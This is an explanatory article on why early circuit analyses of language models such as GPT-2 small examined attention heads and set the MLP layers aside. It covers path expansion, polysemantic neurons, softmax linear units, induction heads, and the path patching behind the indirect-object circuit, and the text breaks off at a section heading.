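# Why early circuit analyses of language models described attention heads and left out the MLPs

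## Attention heads, MLPs and what a circuit is

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, component by component, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers who apply it to language models often look for circuits, small parts of a model's computation that they claim carry out one behaviour. Two of the best-known circuits come from the same model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, but they have little in common. To explain how the model picks the right name at the end of a sentence, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit made up entirely of 26 attention heads. To explain how it picks a year later than one already mentioned, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes a circuit that depends on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The circuits differ partly because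 of the tasks and partly because of which components each team chose to examine.

### The model as a running sum

GPT-2 small predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. Common strings have their own tokens and rarer ones are split, so the year 1700 is one token but 1732 is two, "17" and "32". For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

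The model keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each token position. The vector starts as the sum of a learned embedding for the token and another for its position. Twelve layers then add to it, each with an attention layer of 12 heads followed by an MLP of 3,072 neurons, so the model has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Each head and MLP reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

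If $x^l$ is the stream on entry to layer $l$, the layer does this:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^l + \sum_{h} h(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + m(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $h$ runs over the 12 heads of the layer and $m$ is its MLP. The heads in a layer run in parallel and don't read one another's output, while the MLP runs after them and does read their output. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) unroll the recursion in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, writing the final state of the stream as the sum of the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. The model multiplies that final vector by an output matrix, the unembedding, to get the logits. Multiplication distributes over a sum, so one can split any token's score into the parts that each component added directly. GPT-2 also rescales the stream before each read, a step called layer normalisation, which makes the split slightly inexact. Most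 published formulas omit this step.

### What a head computes and what an MLP computes

A head does two jobs, and its formula keeps them apart. For the head's output at position $i$:

$$A_{ij} = \underset{j \le i}{\text{softmax}}\left(x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j\right), \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ (for "query" and "key") scores how well position $i$ matches each position $j$ up to and including itself. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. The matrix $W_{OV}$ (for "output" and "value") converts the vector at $j$ into what the head adds at $i$. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head will raise the logit of "Mary" as the next token if its $W_{QK}$ makes it attend mostly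 to "Mary" from the last position and its $W_{OV}$ copies names.

An MLP has a shorter formula:

$$m(x)_i = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\, x_i)$$

Each of the 3,072 rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ corresponds to one neuron and measures how far the stream points in a certain direction. In GPT-2, the function $f$ is a smooth curve called GeLU, which takes strongly negative values to nearly zero and leaves strongly positive ones nearly unchanged. Each neuron then adds its column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the stream, scaled by its output from $f$.

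Only heads can carry information between positions, because the head's formula for the output at $i$ contains a sum over other positions $j$, while the MLP's formula involves only $i$. Elhage and colleagues start with a model with no layers, which can only predict the next token from the present one. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but nothing that depends on an earlier word. Adding twelve MLPs without any heads would not remove this limit, because each would still receive only the present token and its position. In the prompt that Hanna and colleagues used, "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the MLPs at the final "17" have no access to the "32" until a head has brought it there.

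The other difference is that a head is linear once its attention pattern is recorded on some input and held fixed. Its output is then a weighted sum of vectors times a matrix, so if two earlier components each wrote something into the stream, the head's output is the sum of what it would have produced from each alone. Elhage and colleagues use this by running a model twice, first to collect the patterns and then with the patterns fixed to the collected values. In a model with only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so an analyst can multiply out the matrices and read off the effect of any path.

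GeLU prevents this for MLPs. It maps 1 to about 0.84 and −1 to about −0.16, which add up to about 0.68, but it maps the sum of the two inputs, 0, to 0. A neuron's response to one signal therefore depends on which other signals are present, so no fixed matrix summarises the layer.

That dependence is also what makes an MLP useful. Elhage and colleagues give an example of something a single head does badly. Suppose a head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" by attending back to "keep". What it adds depends only on the word it attends to, so it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". A neuron can tell the cases apart. If its input weights add 1 when "at" is the present token and 1 when "keep" came earlier, and a learned constant subtracts 1.5, its input is positive only when both conditions hold. (It still needs a head to deliver the news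 about "keep".)

But a head is linear only when its attention pattern is fixed. The pattern depends on the residual stream through a product of two vectors and a softmax, both nonlinear, and where a head attends can be an important part of what it computes.

### Circuits, nodes and edges

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph. The nodes are terms in its computation, such as heads, neurons or embeddings, and the edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The smallest standard example has two nodes. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", which the model should continue with "urs". At the earlier "urs", a head in an early layer writes into the stream that the previous token was "D".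 At the final "D", a head in a later layer attends to the position with that label and makes "urs" more likely. The two heads are the nodes, and an edge connects them because the second reads what the first wrote.

Edges can skip layers. Whatever a component adds to the stream stays there unless something later cancels it, so each component can read the output of every component before it. Under the usual convention, which Chen and colleagues set out, a head receives edges from all components in earlier layers, an MLP receives edges from those and from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives edges from everything. With the embedding as one more source, this gives 11,611 edges for GPT-2 small, or 32,491 if a head's query, key and value count as three separate inputs.

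The analyst also chooses what counts as a node. Wang and colleagues define a node as a head at one token position, and their circuit includes no MLPs. Hanna and colleagues considered all 144 heads and all 12 MLPs as candidates. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) treats each MLP layer as one node but splits every head into four. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, has a single setting that switches between whole components and individual channels and neurons, and GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) searches over blocks, heads and neurons at once. In the older sense of "circuit", which Wang and colleagues contrast with their own, the nodes are features, which are directions in the model's activations that each stand for one concept.

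In a head-only circuit, every node is an attention head. The MLPs keep running, but nobody examines them, and their effects become part of the connections between heads. A search whose candidates are all heads can only return heads, however much the MLPs contribute. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and adds that the subgraph one finds depends on how one defines the graph, selects the edges and measures success.

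### Interventions and scores

To find out whether a node matters, researchers can do a knockout, which replaces the node's output with something uninformative. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set outputs to zero, and later components may rely on an output's usual average value. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Suppose a head's output at a certain position encodes the name "Mary". Averaged over many sentences with the same grammar and random names, the output still encodes that there is a name at that position, but not which name. Mean ablation can still give the rest of the model a value it never received in training. For example, if a component's normal outputs lie on a circle, their average lies at the centre.

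Patching replaces a component's output with the one it produces on a different input. Rai and colleagues describe it as three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The capital city of France is", which the model completes with "Paris". The corrupt run uses "The capital city of Italy is", which gives "Rome". The patch run uses the French prompt again, but the researcher swaps in one component's output from the Italian run. If the model now shifts towards "Rome", that component was carrying information about the country. This swap tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Researchers can also restore a single clean output within the corrupt run, which tests whether the component is enough to bring the behaviour back.

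Researchers can patch an edge as well as a node. For example, they can take two prompts that differ only in "key" and "keys" and give the layer 11 MLP the output that the preceding attention layer produced for "keys". Every other component receives that attention layer's output for "key". Any change in the predicted verb must then have passed through that connection. Path patching extends this to chains of edges.

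Circuit analyses usually measure the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. In the sentence about the drink, it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on such sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Rai and colleagues recommend the measure because components that raise both answers' scores equally don't change it. This is useful for studying how the model chooses between two names, but it misses any component that makes the model expect a name without favouring either.

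Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's performance when researchers knock out every node outside it. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit produce a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56, but all 12 MLPs were still running in that test.

Such a percentage depends on what else the test leaves in place. In many evaluations, a node in the circuit keeps all its outgoing edges, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues tested five models on copying a sequence of tokens and found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a stricter test that keeps only the selected edges. A task can also have more than one faithful circuit. For the name task in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found two sets of edges that each put the right name above the wrong one every time, with every other edge set to zero. The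 two sets shared 4.1% of the edges found in either. A faithful circuit is thus evidence that its components can do the job under the conditions of the test, but only weak evidence that the components outside it play no part.

### The routing view

The two formulas suggest a division of labour, the routing view, in which attention heads move information between positions and MLPs then transform it. Elhage and colleagues state the part about heads directly, writing that their "fundamental action" is "moving information". If this view is right, a task whose answer is already in the prompt, such as repeating the right name, should need little besides heads, while a task whose answer the model has to work out or recall, such as finding a later year, should need MLPs. The architecture guarantees only that MLPs cannot fetch anything from another position. Heads can also compute, since choosing where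 to attend is a computation and $W_{OV}$ can alter the information they move, and MLPs can prepare information for heads to move. The name circuit and the year circuit both appear to fit the routing view, but the name circuit is weak evidence for it because Wang and colleagues did not include MLPs among their nodes.

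## Why the first transformer circuits were studied without MLPs

Head-only analysis began in December 2021, a year before the name-prediction circuit, when Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study of transformers without MLPs. Earlier circuit research had focused on neurons, which transformers have only in their MLPs, so the new work left out the part of the model most like what earlier researchers had studied.

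### Neurons as the units in vision models

The search for circuits started with networks that classify images. *Zoom In* (2020), an introduction to the approach, describes it as finding meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. Distill, the online journal that published it, invited a series of short articles on a single model, InceptionV1, which has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to study one at a time. Some of these neurons detect curves, and the weights between two of them make sense once an analyst knows what each one detects. One curve detector excites another that lies along its tangent, where the same curve would continue.

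In a circuit of this kind, each node contains the nonlinear function. The analyst works out what makes a neuron fire, then follows its weights to the next neuron, without having to multiply anything through the function. This works only if most neurons respond to something a person can name.

Elhage and colleagues thought the circuits approach needed significant rethinking for language models. Networks such as InceptionV1 have nothing like attention heads, and a head's attention score depends on a product of two vectors, whereas the earlier work had mostly dealt with plain linear weights.

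### The attention-only models of 2021

The models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed had at most two layers, typically with 12 heads per layer, while GPT-3 has 96 alternating attention and MLP layers. They left out the MLPs partly because attention heads posed problems that the vision work had not met, and studying heads in isolation allowed "an especially elegant treatment" of those problems. They had also "simply had much less success in understanding MLP layers so far". They called this "a major weakness of our work" and said they planned to address it.

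Elhage and colleagues also acknowledged that leaving out MLPs meant leaving out about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In GPT-2 small, for example, the four weight matrices of an attention layer have about 2.4 million entries in total, and the two matrices of an MLP have about 4.7 million. They added that the share one could understand without the MLPs was smaller than the remaining third, because many heads interact with MLP layers.

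The team still expected the work to carry over to full models, because heads in those models can still pass information directly to one another. They had already found some circuits in larger models that involved only heads and embeddings, including the kind of two-head circuit that continues "Mr D" with "urs" after an earlier "Dursley". They called the second head in this kind of circuit an induction head.

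### How the path expansion works

The elegance came from a piece of algebra that rewrites the model as a sum of separate paths from input tokens to output scores. Let $t_j$ be a vector that picks out the token at position $j$, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding. The models in the 2021 work use position only to compute attention patterns, so the stream at position $j$ starts as $W_E t_j$. After one attention layer, the scores at position $i$ are:

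$$\text{logits}_i = W_U\Big(W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV}\, W_E\, t_j\Big)$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\big)\, t_j$$

The first term is the direct path, which runs from the current token to the output without passing through any head. Each head adds one more term, so a layer with 12 heads gives 13 terms. The matrix products in these terms are tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, one table has some 2.5 billion entries, but each entry is easy to interpret as the amount by which one token raises or lowers the score of another.

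In an example with invented numbers, suppose the text is "keep … at" and the candidate next token is "bay". The direct path's table has a 1 for "at" and "bay". A head puts 0.8 of its attention on "keep" and 0.2 on "at", and its table has a 5 for "keep" and "bay" and a 0 for "at" and "bay". The score for "bay" is then 1 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 5. Changing the head's 5 to a 3 would lower the score by 1.6, whatever the direct path contributed. A second head that added 2 would raise the score from 5 to 7 without changing the other terms. An analyst can therefore study each term separately and add up the results.

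With two layers, the stream passes through two such brackets, and multiplying them out gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms: the direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 paths through one head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues tested whether the two-head paths mattered. They fixed all the attention patterns to their recorded values and reran the model several times, each time letting information pass through one more head in succession. The two-head paths had little effect on how well the model predicted text, so the researchers concentrated on the direct path and the single-head paths.

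This result concerns the information that heads move. Second-layer heads also used first-layer output to decide where to attend, which is how induction heads work. To find this, the team had to expand the attention scores as well. The same method worked because the scores are products of linear terms until the softmax.

Depth limits this approach even without MLPs. An attention-only model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer would have 13¹² terms, about 23 trillion, which is too many for anyone to read. An analyst could still pick out a path and calculate its contribution exactly for given attention patterns.

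### Where an MLP breaks the expansion

Now put an MLP after the attention layer. If $x^{\text{mid}}_i$ is the stream once the heads have written to it, the scores become:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U\Big(x^{\text{mid}}_i + W_{\text{out}}\, f\big(W_{\text{in}}\, x^{\text{mid}}_i\big)\Big)$$

Most of this still expands into separate terms. The stream is the same sum of paths as before, so the input to each neuron is also a sum of paths, one from the present token and one through each head. After $f$, the product $W_U W_{\text{out}}$ gives the effect of each neuron on every token's score, and this effect is linear too. The expansion fails only at $f$, because keeping the paths separate there would require $f(a+b)$ to equal $f(a) + f(b)$, which isn't true for GeLU.

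The "keep … at" neuron from the previous section shows the size of the problem. Its input increases by 1 for each of the two words, and a constant 1.5 is subtracted.

| Present token is "at" | "keep" came earlier | Input to the neuron | Output after GeLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −1.5 | −0.10 |
| yes | no | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| no | yes | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| yes | yes | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Each signal alone lowers the output by about 0.05. If their effects were additive, both together would bring the output to about −0.2, but it is actually 0.35. The effect of "at" is −0.05 when "keep" is absent and +0.50 when it is present, so no single table entry can describe the effect of "at".

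One could try to freeze the neuron, as Elhage and colleagues froze attention patterns. GeLU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, which here is 0.69 when both words are present and 0.31 when only one is. With the factor held at 0.69, the neuron is linear and the paths add up again, but only for that input. The factor is also where the neuron combines the two words, so freezing it leaves out what the analyst wants to explain. Freezing a head's attention pattern has a similar drawback, but a layer of GPT-2 small has only 12 patterns to explain separately, compared with 3,072 neurons. In a deeper model, the neurons of one layer also feed into those of the next, and a chain of nonlinear functions doesn't expand into separate paths at all.

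Elhage and colleagues concluded that MLPs would probably have to be studied as in the vision work, by finding out what each neuron represents, how the model computes it and how later layers use it. They described a fairly clean way to do this with the partial expansions above, but it depended on finding neurons with an identifiable meaning.

### Neurons with several meanings

There was some reason to expect individual neurons to represent single features. GeLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages a model to assign one feature to one neuron. The residual stream has no comparable axes, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. MLPs also have four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so features should have more room. In practice, Elhage and colleagues found it much harder to form hypotheses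 about neurons than about heads. The exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

A common obstacle is that a neuron may be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a vision model responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Language models have the problem too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, which found that the neurons examined in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

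This removes the advantage of using neurons as the nodes of a circuit. Suppose the "keep … at" neuron also fired on French dates. Its input weights would mix the conditions for both, and its output weights would raise the logits of "bay" and of the tokens that usually follow a French date. An edge from this neuron to a later one could carry either signal, and the weights alone would not show which.

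*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why attention-only models had escaped this difficulty by comparing a network's parameters to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. A line of code is hard to understand without knowing what its variables stand for. The path expansion rewrites an attention-only model as tables from tokens to tokens, with no intermediate variables left to interpret. MLPs don't allow that rewriting, so the analyst has to work out what the activations mean.

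The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. For example, a plane can hold only two directions at right angles, but three at 120 degrees to one another. Reading the value of one of those three features then also picks up −0.5 times the value of each of the others, which is tolerable if the features rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., September 2022) developed the idea further with small artificial networks. If the hypothesis is right, polysemantic neurons are useful to the model, and training it to avoid them is likely to make it worse at predicting text.

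### Softmax linear units

*Softmax Linear Units* reports an attempt to train models whose neurons would be easier to read. The team replaced GeLU with a function they called SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax runs over the neurons of the layer, so strongly activated neurons suppress weaker ones. An input of (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature represented by a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training therefore favors giving each feature its own neuron.

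This change alone made the models perform like ones 30 to 50% smaller, as expected under the superposition hypothesis. The team recovered the lost performance by adding another layer normalisation after the SoLU. With it, models from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

To test whether the neurons were easier to understand, members of the team looked at text snippets, usually 20, on which a neuron fired strongly, without knowing which kind of model the neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and marked it as interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons marked interpretable rose from about 35% with GeLU to about 60% with SoLU. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

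The test was weak. Other researchers had needed two papers and seven lines of evidence to confirm that a handful of neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. The team later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several others when it fires weakly. They also found signs that SoLU was hiding some features. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but the added normalisation scales it back up, so the model can still use the feature while analysts looking at the activations see very little of it.

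SoLU also has to be part of a model from the start of training, so it didn't help with a model like GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had already trained with GeLU.

Even so, the SoLU models gave the team a first view of what MLPs do at different depths. Many neurons in early layers assembled tokens into words, such as one that fired on "ing" when it completed "Trending". Others distinguished uses of the same token, with separate neurons for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Neurons in the middle layers represented more abstract features, such as numbers that count people, and some late neurons turned words back into tokens. Before this, the team wrote, they had made very little progress on the first MLP layer of any model, despite significant effort. If early neurons do this work in ordinary models too, the heads in later layers operate on words that MLPs helped to assemble, and a circuit made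 only of heads leaves out that step.

Researchers have since found ways to study MLPs in models that are already trained, such as transcoders, which imitate an MLP with a wider and sparser layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features found by sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features. This suggests that the pessimism of 2021 and 2022 about using neurons as circuit nodes was partly misplaced, though a single neuron may still have several meanings.

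### How the evidence on induction heads was graded

Three months after the attention-only study, many of the same researchers moved on to models with MLPs. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) hypothesized that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it by how much lower the model's loss, or prediction error, was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, and induction heads formed in the same period.

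MLPs affected even the definition of an induction head. In the 2021 study, the team identified these heads from their weights. That analysis is much more complicated in large models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined the heads by behaviour instead. They counted a head as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's score.

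The team graded their own evidence by type of model, and this is their summary of the strongest argument in each case:

| Claim about in-context learning | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

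The causal evidence came from removing attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times across all the models. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. The team considered the same experiments "only suggestive" about the main mechanism in models with MLPs. In attention-only models, in-context learning is essentially the sum of the heads' contributions, so removing a head shows its share. This measurement can be misleading in models with MLPs, because some in-context learning could come from heads and neurons working together.

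The neuron in the table above shows why. Removing the head that delivers "keep" lowers the neuron's output by 0.50, from 0.35 to −0.15. Removing only the signal from "at" would also lower it by 0.50. These losses add up to 1.00, but the two signals together raised the output by only 0.45. An experimenter who removed only the head would attribute the whole 0.50 to it, even though the head only delivered a word and the neuron combined the two signals.

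Olsson and colleagues had no such experiments for their largest models, because the computation needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model. They also wrote that they were "unable to reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers". For large models they relied on similarities with small ones and on examples, such as an induction head in a model with 13 billion parameters that also attended to the matching words of a translated sentence. The head's output didn't always raise the score of the right word directly, and they guessed that later layers had to process it further. They also suggested that heads like this one may rely on earlier layers that represent an English word and its French equivalent in the same way. If either suggestion is right, part of the translation happens outside the head, possibly in MLPs.

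### Too hard, or thought secondary

Researchers may have left out MLPs because they thought attention heads did the interesting computation, or because they thought MLPs mattered but were too hard to study. Some passages fit the first explanation. Elhage and colleagues said that many circuits in full models run mainly through heads and that some of these circuits seem very important. Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that one kind of head, the induction head, accounts for most in-context learning, a very general ability.

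But the texts support the second explanation much better. In 2021 the team called the omission of MLPs a major weakness and said that large parts of a model's behaviour would remain unexplained without them. In an appendix, they wrote that they had focused on heads because they "got a lot more early traction" there. In June 2022, *Softmax Linear Units* described the failure to understand MLPs as "a major blocker to further progress". In February 2023, Chris Olah, who co-wrote all these papers, added a note to the 2021 paper that still called the lack of traction on MLPs the paper's biggest weakness.

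Researchers might play down their own results out of modesty, but the team's later work also suggests that it didn't consider MLPs secondary. Within six months of the attention-only study, the team had trained models of up to 50 billion parameters with a new activation function, just to make MLP neurons easier to interpret.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation. Attention heads were new and their mathematics was attractive, which would have been reasons to start with them even if MLPs had been easier. These texts also come from one group of researchers, so they aren't evidence of why Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of the name circuit in GPT-2 small.

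## The indirect-object circuit and how its method passed over the MLPs

Wang and colleagues wrote in an appendix that attention heads were "our main subject of interest" because heads are the only modules that move information between token positions, and their task depends on such movement. They acknowledged that MLPs could still transform the information at each position. They also reported there that the model fails the task without its MLPs, yet the circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the model's performance. Both results can hold because the methods used to find and test the circuit left the MLPs working.

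### The task and the 26 heads

The team called the task indirect object identification. Each prompt names two people and then repeats one of them as the subject of a second clause, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, so the model should continue with "Mary". The team built the prompts from 15 templates, using 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. Every name, place and object was a single token, so each position played the same role in all prompts from the same template. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time and gave the indirect object an average probability of 49%.

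A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the one that is left. The circuit does this with seven classes of heads. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, with both counted from 0.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
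| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the previous word was "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal the same repetition |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Read the signal and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Attend to names and lower their scores |
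| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Mostly take over when the Name Movers are missing |

The Duplicate Token and Induction Heads detect the repeated name at the second "John". The S-Inhibition Heads then carry this information to the final "to", where it lowers the Name Movers' attention to "John". The Name Movers attend directly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name to the final position in one step.

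Wang and colleagues also examined what the S-Inhibition Heads write. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts and found two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. A simple formula fits the results:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 when the position signal is unchanged and −1 when it points to the other name. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the prompt. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the name signal. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the team measured −3.16, so the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

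If the model looks for the name that appears only once, as the circuit suggests, repeating that name should cause more errors. The team tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the share of prompts on which the model ranked the subject above the correct name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the share was 0.4%. The team conceded that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, but the result supports their account of how the heads use repetition.

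### How path patching works

The team found the heads by starting at the logits and working backwards. At each stage, they looked for heads that directly influenced the part of the circuit they had already found. They introduced path patching to separate a head's direct influence from its influence through other heads.

The method uses pairs of prompts. The original prompt repeats a name, and the new prompt comes from the same template but has three unrelated names, so no name is the obvious answer. To measure the effect of a head $h$ on a set of receivers, the researchers do the following:

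1. Run the model on both prompts and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving $h$ its output from the new prompt and freezing every other head at its output from the original prompt. The MLPs and layer normalisations recompute their outputs from whatever reaches them.
3. During this run, record what arrives at the receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream.
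4. Run the original prompt a last time with the recorded values in place at the receivers, and let everything after them run normally.
5. Compare the logit difference with the original one, and average the change over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

The first search used the final state of the residual stream as the receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The team then used the Name Movers' queries as receivers and found the S-Inhibition Heads. Using those heads' values as receivers, they found the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads.

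Step 2 determines which effects count as direct. Because the other heads are frozen, $h$ cannot act through them, but it can still act through any MLP along the way. Wang and colleagues explicitly defined direct paths as those that run through residual connections and MLPs but not through other heads.

Many routes fit this definition. Three MLPs lie between head 9.9 and the logits, in layers 9, 10 and 11. A path can pass through or skip each one, which gives 2³ = 8 routes, only one of which avoids the MLPs. Seven MLPs lie between head 0.1 and head 7.3, which gives 128 routes. The circuit diagram shows each set of routes as a single arrow, so the MLPs are part of the edges.

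Path patching doesn't require this treatment of MLPs. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths in any computational graph and noted that the original version had used heads as senders and receivers. Hanna and colleagues treated MLPs as nodes when they applied path patching to the year task. But *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) kept the original convention, patching only paths between heads and letting the MLPs recompute.

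### A toy case

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a head writes $x = 2$ into the stream, and an MLP that is part of an edge reads the stream and adds $3 \cdot \max(0, x-1)$. The output is the sum, 2 + 3 = 5.

Suppose a head adds 2 to the output and an MLP that reads the head's result adds 3, for a total of 5. If an experimenter removes the head and recomputes the MLP, the MLP receives 0 and adds nothing, so the output falls by 5. If the experimenter instead freezes the MLP at its earlier value, the MLP still adds 3, so the output falls by only 2. Path patching, as Wang and colleagues used it, recomputes the MLP and so assigns all 5 units to the head.

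Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe how to separate the routes by giving each one its own copy of the input. Here the output becomes $x_0 + 3 \cdot \max(0, x_1 - 1)$, where $x_0$ is the copy on the direct route and $x_1$ is the copy that goes through the MLP. Both copies start at 2. Setting only $x_0$ to 0 lowers the output by 2, setting only $x_1$ to 0 lowers it by 3, and setting both to 0 lowers it by 5.

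Now suppose that the head writes its 2 in a direction that doesn't directly affect the output, and that the MLP converts it into an answer by adding $5 \cdot \max(0, x-1)$. The output is again 5, but this time all of it comes from the MLP.

| | MLP boosts the head's signal | MLP makes the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing removed | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Loss when the head goes and the MLP recomputes | 5 | 5 |
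| Loss when the head goes and the MLP stays frozen | 2 | 0 |

With recomputed MLPs, the score is 5 in both cases, so an analyst cannot tell from it whether the head wrote the answer or only supplied input to the MLP. If the MLPs were frozen instead, the head in the second case would seem to have no effect, although the model cannot produce the answer without it. Recomputing the MLPs is therefore the better choice for finding out which heads matter.

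The team had separate evidence that the Name Movers, the heads at the end of the circuit, write the names themselves, whatever later MLPs add. They multiplied these heads' outputs directly by the output matrix, a calculation that involves no MLP. The more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

The team had no such evidence for the earlier connections. They could not say exactly what the position signal is, but suspected that it encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because lengthening the start of the prompt left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56). They also didn't investigate how the Induction Heads' output becomes a position signal. Two MLPs lie between an Induction Head in layer 5 and an S-Inhibition Head in layer 7, and either could alter the signal without appearing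 in the circuit.

### What the 87% depends on

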